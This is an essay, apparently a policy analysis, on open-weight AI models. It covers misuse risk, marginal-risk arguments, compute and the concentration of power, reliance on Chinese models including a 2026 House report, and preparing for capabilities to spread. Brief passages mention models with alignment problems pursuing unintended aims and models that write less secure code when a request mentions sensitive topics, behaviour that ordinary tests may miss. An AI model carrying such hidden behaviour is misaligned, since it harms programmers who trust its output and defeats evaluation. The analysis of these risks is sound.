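Bostrom says a general defence against inventions like easy nukes would require constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps before the invention arrives. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. People who favour open models because they distrust concentrated power would presumably share Hanson's concern about governance. But if Bostrom is right about the danger, releasing a model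 that made mass killing easy could lead to the surveillance state they fear.

### Keeping capability from rogue actors

A less drastic approach is to keep the most dangerous abilities away from the people most likely to use them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat superpowers and "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) as separate problems. They expect superpowers to deter each other. If one country tried to build AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals could sabotage the project, for example by hacking its data centres. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what these groups can do.

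Hendrycks and colleagues cite nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a precedent. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on all three because neither country wanted them to reach actors they couldn't trust, and they see a similar shared interest with China over AI. The comparison works less well for model weights than for uranium, which is hard to produce and which inspectors can measure, because copying a model costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. That is one reason they also want governments to track AI chips.

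They want a technology to spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider it debatable whether to restrict it. They would limit its spread only if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put models with the skills of an expert virologist in this last category, and propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of such models. Vetted scientists could still use those skills through a closed service. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI favours attackers, and the answer may differ between biology and computer security.

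Hendrycks and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to protect model weights from the most capable foreign governments, because closing every route for espionage could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They worry more about releasing the weights publicly, because terrorists are far more likely than a rival superpower to create a biological weapon.

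### Amodei's order of threats

Dario Amodei's primary concern in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks China is the country most capable of this, but not the only one. The danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

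Amodei's second group of dangers covers misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks and the risk that models have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights could make these dangers worse, wherever the model comes from.

The two rankings compare slightly different risks. Hendrycks and colleagues weigh public release against theft by a superpower, while Amodei weighs misuse against an authoritarian lead in AI. But they also seem to disagree about deterrence. Terrorists are the more pressing problem if rivals can reliably sabotage any attempt at dominance, but otherwise a lasting military advantage for one government could be worse than anything a small group might do.

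Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because the ban would not stop foreign armies, or terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American companies. He prefers chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wants to use those tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous.

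He does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If failure blocks its release, the policy would ban dangerous open-weight models but not open-weight models in general. The difference could soon matter. Alexander reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many supporters of open models would judge each release by its marginal risk. If attackers can already get the same help from an older model or a textbook, blocking the new model inconveniences honest users without protecting anyone. The comparison should also include closed models, because people already try to misuse them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* points out that AI companies know this from their own usage data.

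Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version for malicious tasks, tested it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts as existing models change, and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

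Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can accumulate into a large one, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. Suppose 1,000 actors each start with a *q* of 0.01%, and each new release raises *q* by a tenth. The first release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 9.5% to 10.4%. After ten releases the chance is 23%, and after 25 it is 66%, even though each developer could truthfully report raising *q* by only a tenth over the previous model.

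A second difficulty arises when two companies are about to publish equally capable models. Each can say its release adds no risk because the other company's model will be available anyway. Both statements may be true, even though the two releases together create the new risk. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2025, would avoid this problem, as would an absolute limit like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose for expert virology.

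Neither rule would help much if only some developers followed it. An American company that held back a model for exceeding the limit would lose customers. If a Chinese company then published an equivalent four months later, attackers would have been delayed by only those four months.

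## The view that power stays concentrated even when models are cheap

Sceptics doubt that cheap AI will strengthen weaker actors, though people who welcome it and people who fear it usually agree that it will. The advances that make last year's model affordable to a small company also help the companies that spend the most build a better one, so the small company may gain a great deal and still be as far behind as before.

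### Why cheaper training helps the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out this argument as a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute for training. Hardware prices determine how many calculations the money buys (*f*ₕ), and the quality of the training methods determines how well an AI model trained with that many calculations performs (*f*ₐ). Performance is therefore

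*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both steps improve over time, sometimes very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Such improvements have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that every developer, including the biggest spenders, can get better performance from a given budget.

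If training costs fall threefold a year, a capability that cost $100 million will cost about $11 million two years later, so many more companies will be able to afford it. But a leader that still spends $100 million will then get nine times the effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better hardware and methods. A follower that spends $11 million will only match the leader's position from two years earlier, and will stay two years behind if both budgets stay the same.

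Leaders' budgets have grown. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to show that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or about twofold a year. If the leader in the example doubles its budget every year and the follower doesn't, then within two years the follower's delay grows from two years to more than three.

These delays are much longer than the four months by which open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones, mainly because the basic model assumes each actor uses only AI it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption, because a developer that publishes its weights lets everyone else skip the cost of training. A hospital can download Kimi K3 instead of spending $11 million on a training run, but it relies on a developer with a budget close to the leaders' to keep publishing.

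### Last year's best and this year's best

Claims that AI is getting cheaper and that it is getting more expensive can both be true, because they often concern different models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends by multiplying the number of tokens models used on a set of tests by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The cost of running the newest frontier models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

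Suppose a bank pays $1 for a difficult analysis by the best available model. At the low end of both ranges, an equally good analysis would cost 4 cents two years later, but one by the newest frontier model would cost $9.

Some prices since then fit this pattern. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and left the price of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged, according to the personal notes site dsebastien. Other prices don't fit it, such as that of Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the Arena ranking in late November at the same list price as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cost of using each model also depends on how many tokens it uses, which list prices don't include.

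### Leicht's case for scarcity

The policy writer Anton Leicht made a broader version of the argument in *Cut Off* (May 2026). Leicht was responding to people, especially in middle powers, who expected tokens to be abundant and thought that good models would be enough, even if they weren't the best. Leicht expected access to frontier models to become scarce for three reasons.

One reason for developers to limit access to their models is security. A developer whose model can find serious software flaws has good reason to give it to trusted defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Distillation adds a commercial reason. If a rival can use it to copy much of a model's ability within six months, the original developer has only that long to earn back its research costs. Leicht therefore expected stricter identity checks and less open access.

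A shortage of compute also keeps power concentrated. Serving one more customer with ordinary software costs very little, but every request to an AI model takes up chips. When chips are short, serving one customer means turning away or slowing down another. Efficiency gains don't solve this for anyone who needs the best model. They may make Mythos-level ability very cheap within a year, but Leicht did not expect them to make "Mythos 2" cheaper than Mythos.

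Finally, Leicht expected the US government to use any control over access for its own ends. Intelligence agencies might want to exploit flaws in software before its owners could fix them, and the Trump administration often uses American leverage in one area to win concessions on unrelated issues.

Leicht expected new models to go first to security agencies, then to trusted defenders (mostly American), then to vetted companies. Everyone else would get them months later, often inside limited products, and by then the next generation would be going through the same stages.

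The forecast has been fairly accurate about government involvement. Only a month after it, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, the order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time. The forecast has been less accurate about general access. Anthropic lifted the suspension once the controls ended, and by late 2026 ordinary customers could buy Fable 5.2, although with limits on biology and security questions. So far, access to particular abilities has been restricted more than access to whole models.

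Leicht didn't welcome this future and wanted more data centres built to prevent it. Of the problems the three arguments raise, a lack of compute is the easiest to fix with money, although one country's chip purchases may leave another without enough.

### Unreleased models and large numbers of copies

The capability lag compares publicly available models, so it leaves out the time a developer spends using a model internally before release. If a developer uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, outsiders using the open model are seven months behind the developer's staff. Competitors also can't distil a model through a public service if the developer doesn't offer one.

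The developer could use those months to improve its next model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers might use automated workers to make their own hardware and training methods more efficient. Leading developers also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023.

Even a small private advantage would compound. If a leader's efficiency improves fourfold a year and everyone else's threefold, the leader gets 1.8 times as much as its competitors from each dollar after two years and 4.2 times as much after five. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures. But companies lose their advantage when employees take secrets to new jobs or competitors make the same discovery, and a company that keeps its best model private for long gives up revenue it needs to train the next one.

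A leader would keep another advantage even if everyone had identical weights, because it could run more copies of the model. Suppose a ministry and a cloud company both download Kimi K3 to search a million files of code for flaws, and one server can check 1,000 files a day. The ministry would need almost three years with one server, while the company could finish in a day with 1,000 servers, soon enough to repair or exploit the flaws it finds.

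Extra copies help less when they all work on one problem. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 1,000 make success almost certain, so going to 10,000 adds practically nothing. A large stock of chips is therefore most useful to an organization with many separate jobs, such as a company defending thousands of customers or an army attacking thousands of targets.

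### The good-enough reply

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the leaders' advantage. They use a scaling law, an equation fitted to earlier training runs, to predict a model's error in guessing the next piece of text. Some of this error is unavoidable, and the rest is proportional to *C*^−0.155, where *C* is effective compute. Nine times the compute therefore removes only 29% of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes almost 90 times the compute.

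They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Better hardware and methods make every dollar go 3.92 times as far each year for both. Their equation gives these results:

| Years | Leader's budget | Avoidable error left for the leader | Avoidable error left for the $1,000 developer | Gap in percentage points |
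|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| 10 | $336 million | 2% | 12% | 10 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.2% | 4% | 4 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, no matter how fast its spending grows. With an older estimate of the exponent, the peak comes after about ten years, so the timing is much less certain than the pattern of rise and fall.

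The equation describes how well models imitate human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. They also make an exception for contests, where one side can win by finding situations the other handles badly.

A small difference in error rates can also have a large practical effect. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%. A user who checks each step will hardly notice the difference. But if one wrong step makes the whole task fail, the first model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while the second has the same chance with a task of about 693.

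*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this point. If a performance measure has an upper limit, such as the share of correct answers, the gap between big and small spenders always closes eventually. If it has no limit, such as the length of task a model can finish, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Such growth is so slow that the biggest spenders keep a lead on most unlimited measures.

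Chess illustrates both cases. A cheap smartphone can beat any human champion, so a supercomputer adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people, but it may help a lot in a tournament between chess programs.

### Fixed tasks and contests

Whether power stays concentrated therefore depends mainly on whether users need a model that can do the job (*absolute capability*) or one that is better than somebody else's (*relative capability*).

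| Use | What decides the result | How useful a slightly older model is |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Whether the answer is correct and clear | Nearly as useful as the best |
| Recognizing handwriting | Accuracy, which passed 99% in the early 2000s | Just as useful |
| Bargaining over a price | Partly the ability of the other side's model | Usually less, though it varies by supplier |
| Financial trading | Acting on an opportunity before others do | Possibly very little |
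| Cyber conflict | Finding and using, or repairing, flaws before an opponent does | Useful for some stages, weaker at others |

Much everyday work belongs near the top of the table, and open models keep making more of it affordable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. If GPT-5.2 could handle a company's customer complaints, the company can now download a model that probably can too.

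However, the number of uses in each category is a poor measure of power. A country could run its tax offices, schools and hospitals on good-enough models and still lose a cyber conflict to an opponent with better ones. A good-enough model can also be dangerous in a terrorist's hands, even if others have better ones.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some direct evidence on relative ability from bargaining. AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Some agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, and others used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less, a substantial difference when the median price was $12. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through an Opus agent and $35 through a Haiku agent.

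The employees didn't notice the difference, and rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 who used both models, each in a separate trial market, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A company could be satisfied with a cheap negotiating agent while losing money on its deals. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the better model, but *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models won better prices as both buyers and sellers.

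A stronger model's advantage is less reliable when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When they replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's best Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. Instructions about how much the agents would lose by delaying affected the split far more than the choice of model.

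Their results also support the good-enough reply. The weakest models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best. A company that mainly wants to avoid money-losing contracts gets almost all of that protection from a mid-range model.

In cybersecurity, how far cheap models spread power seems to depend on the stage of the work. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that small open models recovered much of the analysis when given the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. Fort, whose company AISLE sells security tools, argues that the system built around a model matters more than the model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* also quotes him as saying that many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.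 If he is right, cheap models can make up for lower quality with numbers, though running so many again favours whoever has the most chips.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the test did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws if given only a large body of code to search. Turning a flaw into a working attack may also require a model as capable as Mythos. In July 2026, government testers judged Kimi K3 to be significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber ability, including at developing such attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A state relying on Kimi K3 could probably find and repair many flaws in its own software, but it would be at a disadvantage in a race to exploit new ones.

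## The view that cheap models move dependence to another supplier

Critics of Chinese open-weight models argue that many countries and businesses adopting them are replacing dependence on one supplier with dependence on another. A state that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers can use AI without an American company's permission, but it relies on a Chinese company to make the next version.

The US government has given customers reasons to switch. On June 12, 2026, it issued an order that took Claude Fable 5 away from customers worldwide. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 the next day. It published the model's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, Zhipu's founder took advantage of the timing by lamenting the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" on social media.

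CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes the strongest case against switching to Chinese models. It argues that their widespread use gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and carries party ideology and security weaknesses into foreign systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Running a downloaded copy protects its owner from only some of these kinds of influence.

### The House report of November 2026

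On November 20, 2026, two US House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a classified annex. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar (Select Committee on China) and Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security Committee), produced the report and released it with a statement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

During their seven-month inquiry, the chairmen obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted security executives and American frontier developers, some of which compete with the Chinese companies. The three case studies are "illustrative, not exhaustive", so they show how some companies use Chinese models but don't establish how many do.

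IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, its main model, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only because an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer.

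All three companies told the chairmen that they chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the chairmen's figure that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. That is an extreme case, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same list price as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The chairmen also didn't estimate the cost of running an open model on a company's own machines.

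In their foreword, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published with the report, they attribute the low prices partly to the Chinese state. They write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute. They also accuse the developers of copying American models through distillation. They expect prices to rise and conditions to worsen once customers depend on the models. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

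Other research supports the claim that subsidies exist but suggests they are less decisive. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups and a national network for sharing computing power, but credits most of the industry's growth to private companies and finds that the state has allocated chips wastefully. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China spends only 15–20% as much as the United States on AI infrastructure. DeepSeek fits the chairmen's description better. It is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

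The chairmen compare Chinese AI to equipment from the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. Drones made by the Chinese company DJI also became common among police forces, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

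The comparison with network equipment probably overstates how hard it is to replace a model. Network equipment is bolted to towers, and its owner needs parts and software from the maker for as long as the equipment operates. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, makes the Grok models, so Cursor has an in-house replacement and a commercial reason to prefer it.

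The chairmen are more persuasive when they argue that models are harder to trace than equipment. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a tower. But a company can download a model, retrain it, rename it and sell it inside another product, as Anysphere did, and its customers may never learn where the model came from.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Most usage figures come from OpenRouter, an American marketplace that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. Uren cites figures showing that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens in requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that in October the three most popular models on the whole marketplace were Chinese. CNBC's figures for American companies are lower. *China vows to firmly protect firms'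 rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites them as showing that Chinese models' weekly share had stayed above 30% since early February and had reached 46%.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical. They want to compare models and are likely to care about price, while a bank with a large OpenAI contract doesn't appear in the figures. Counting tokens also gives a lot of weight to cheap bulk work. A model that sorts a million receipts will outrank one that checks a merger agreement, although the second job may matter more to the company.

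OpenRouter's records also leave out companies that run Qwen on their own servers, which is why the chairmen warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

Download counts capture some of this private use. Over the year before the House report, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had made over 100,000 modified versions of Qwen by March 2026. But one download can serve millions of customers or go unused. Together, the figures show that Chinese models are common in the United States, but they don't give a reliable estimate of those models' share of all AI use.

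### National models and the organization in Shanghai

Some governments have funded national models that turned out to be built on Chinese ones. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by Geniac, the Japanese government's AI program. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Another Geniac-funded model, from the Japanese company Abeja, is built on Qwen, as is Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion.

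This is understandable, because few countries could train a model of this quality themselves. But if Rakuten wants a much better base for its next model, it must wait for another developer to publish one, and the best ones have recently been mostly Chinese.

China is also building an institution around its models, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal and South Africa, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). China has outlined plans for about 5,000 training opportunities through centers linked to groups such as the African Union and BRICS.

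Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to offer developing countries finance before its rivals did. They note that a bank has to approve and pay out each loan, whereas WAICO's members already have the models. This weakens China's leverage, because a developer cannot take back published weights the way a lender can hold back the next payment.

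China may gain influence more gradually, through technical standards. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who calls this "using technology to carry rules" and expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". A health ministry that trains its staff on Qwen and buys software built for it would have some reason to keep using it, even though it could legally and technically switch. Homeland Security Newswire adds that an institution that can spread a resource "can also meter it". WAICO could ration training and advice, but not models that anyone can already download.

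### Beijing's account of its policy

Chinese leaders describe open models as a way to share the benefits of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also promised to help developing countries build their AI abilities and to prevent a "new historical injustice".

Many listeners took this as an endorsement of open-weight releases. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, points out that "open source and openness" is a slogan from China's 2017 AI plan, where it refers to sharing technology in general. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also used the speech to ask countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Chinese law likewise requires equal emphasis on development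 and security. Webster concludes that Beijing supports open models but hasn't decided how to balance them against control.

Webster lists several reasons why the Chinese government has not yet stopped releases of open models. They improve China's reputation, may bring customers to its cloud companies, and undercut expensive American services. Officials probably don't expect dissidents to gain much from them, because people in China must verify their identity to reach a large audience online. American developers tend to be ahead, so officials can also watch for dangers from American models before deciding what Chinese companies may publish. Webster expects officials to intervene only if security risks that they cannot reduce by other means outweigh the benefits.

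Chinese companies have their own reasons for publishing model weights. Zhipu kept its main model closed in 2024 but changed course after the success of DeepSeek's R1. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that a Chinese company has to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its online service. Foreign customers' fear of depending on China is therefore one reason Chinese companies let them download the weights.

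On October 16, Beijing moved toward tighter control. The Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export a model's weights if it passed any one of three limits:

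- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, about five times as many as the largest Chinese models have used;
- at least two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models had reached by October 20;
- a place among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), differs slightly by tying the parameter limit to models trained on data that China considers important to its security.

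The draft has large exceptions for open models. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, exempts technology already made public through open-source release, and officials have promised automatic licences for new open-source exports. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and is not targeting any country. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the parameter limit, in early November. In December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

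The draft would make it easier for Beijing to exploit foreign dependence, though it doesn't prove that Beijing plans to. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the list has mostly covered technologies, such as rare-earth processing, where China's dominance gives it leverage. The government could later replace automatic licences with discretionary ones. The draft also doesn't control foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and online services, so the government would regulate most closely the kind of access that leaves users least dependent on China.

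### What a downloaded copy protects against

Anyone who uses a service hosted in China sends their questions, code and documents there. An April 2025 House report found that DeepSeek's chatbot collected users' chat histories, device details and typing patterns and sent them to China, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025). War on the Rocks adds that China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help the security services, and extends this concern to open-weight models. But a developer can only hand over data it has, and Alibaba doesn't receive a company's questions when the company runs Qwen on its own machines.

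Moolenaar seems to have missed this distinction at first. According to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, he said when the inquiry began that Chinese companies could give Beijing the data "they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere". Airbnb then explained that its models run on servers in the United States, and the November report accepts that running models there substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology quoted by Semafor, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. This is right about data but less convincing about the other kinds of influence, which can persist wherever the model runs.

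If China stopped publishing models, people with downloaded copies would have to find improvements elsewhere. The chairmen say the best American open-weight model placed tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Users who want both open weights and the best performance therefore have few suppliers outside China.

Beijing would still find it hard to aim this threat at one country. If Alibaba openly releases a model during a dispute between China and Japan, Japanese companies can download it too. To keep it from them, China would have to end the open release, which would also hurt the countries it is courting through WAICO. It could instead license new models to friendly countries, though a copy might leak.

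Chinese companies would also lose from a break with their foreign customers. Chinese customers pay little for text models, and Asia Society describes foreign demand as the developers' "growth engine". In Hirschman's terms, this shared loss makes China's threat of a break less credible than it would be if only the foreign customers suffered.

Companies can also withhold models for commercial reasons. Webster thinks this probably explains why Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its largest models.

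A company that downloads a model is still bound by its licence. Webster reports that Alibaba has followed Moonshot in seeking a share of revenue from outside companies that sell access to its models. An American cloud company that built a large business on Alibaba's Qwen models could face an unexpected bill or have to negotiate with a company subject to Chinese law.

However, a licence gives its owner a legal claim but no way to switch the model off. Alibaba would probably have to go to an American court to enforce its licence against an American company, and Beijing has little influence there. Most users are also too small for these terms to matter, and those who dislike them can choose a model such as GLM-5.2, whose MIT licence requires no payment. Licences are therefore mainly a commercial risk for large hosting companies, which may pass some of the cost on to their customers.

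Downloading a model offers the least protection against hidden behavior, because whatever the developer trained into the weights comes with the file. Censorship is the simplest example. The 2025 House report found that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. Filters on the hosted service could account for part of that, but Webster notes that Chinese developers also build some political discipline into the weights.

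Worse security would be harder to notice. The November report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. The finding doesn't show that anyone intended this, since training a model to avoid certain topics might also make it write worse code when a request mentions them. But programmers who trust the code are exposed to its security flaws whether or not anyone intended them.

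The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss such behavior. Uren finds this part of their report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect. Closed American models can also have hidden flaws, and customers have fewer ways to look for them because they cannot examine the weights. The concern about Chinese models is stronger mainly because their developers answer to a government with a motive to cause harm.

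DoorDash told the chairmen that it treats everything a model produces or proposes as untrusted, allows only secure file formats and uses several overlapping controls. It also checks files against a digital fingerprint, which would reveal whether somebody had altered a file after publication, but not whether its developer had put something harmful in it. Limiting what a model can do is more useful. A model that only summarizes support calls and has no internet connection can do little damage even if it has a hidden flaw, while one that writes software for a power grid could do a lot.

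### Bans and labels in the United States

The US order made public in October 2026 bars DeepSeek from civilian agencies and requires them to remove any of its products they already have. Zhang reports that it also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's models. Read literally, the order would keep Rakuten AI 3.0 out of those agencies.

Garbarino and Moolenaar want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions. They would also remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, to make hidden use easier to find.

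Three people told Reuters that Trump administration officials had discussed a lighter measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Such a rule would have revealed the origin of Composer 2. But unless companies also had to disclose where the model runs, customers couldn't tell whether Airbnb was running Qwen on American servers or sending their messages to China. The government might have had to post a notice itself, because Reuters had found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

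In August, CNAS argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It called for better evidence about the models and for direct action against their developers. Uren thinks the best proposal in the House report is for the United States to produce good open models of its own. The chairmen suggest a national initiative with public compute, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

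Without such models, a broad ban would send many businesses back to the closed services they had left. The chairmen seem to recognize this. In a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they accepted that Chinese models can give American companies an alternative to "a small number of proprietary model providers".

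## The view that society should prepare before capabilities spread

Some researchers expect dangerous AI capabilities to reach almost everyone eventually, whatever governments prefer. They share many of the fears about attackers that lead others to oppose open models, but they think controls on access can only delay the spread. They therefore concentrate on how hospitals, software makers and health agencies should use the delay to prepare.

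### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". The buffer is useful because defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner was replying to Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. She agrees that terrorists will attempt attacks and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, but she objects to making nonproliferation permanent.

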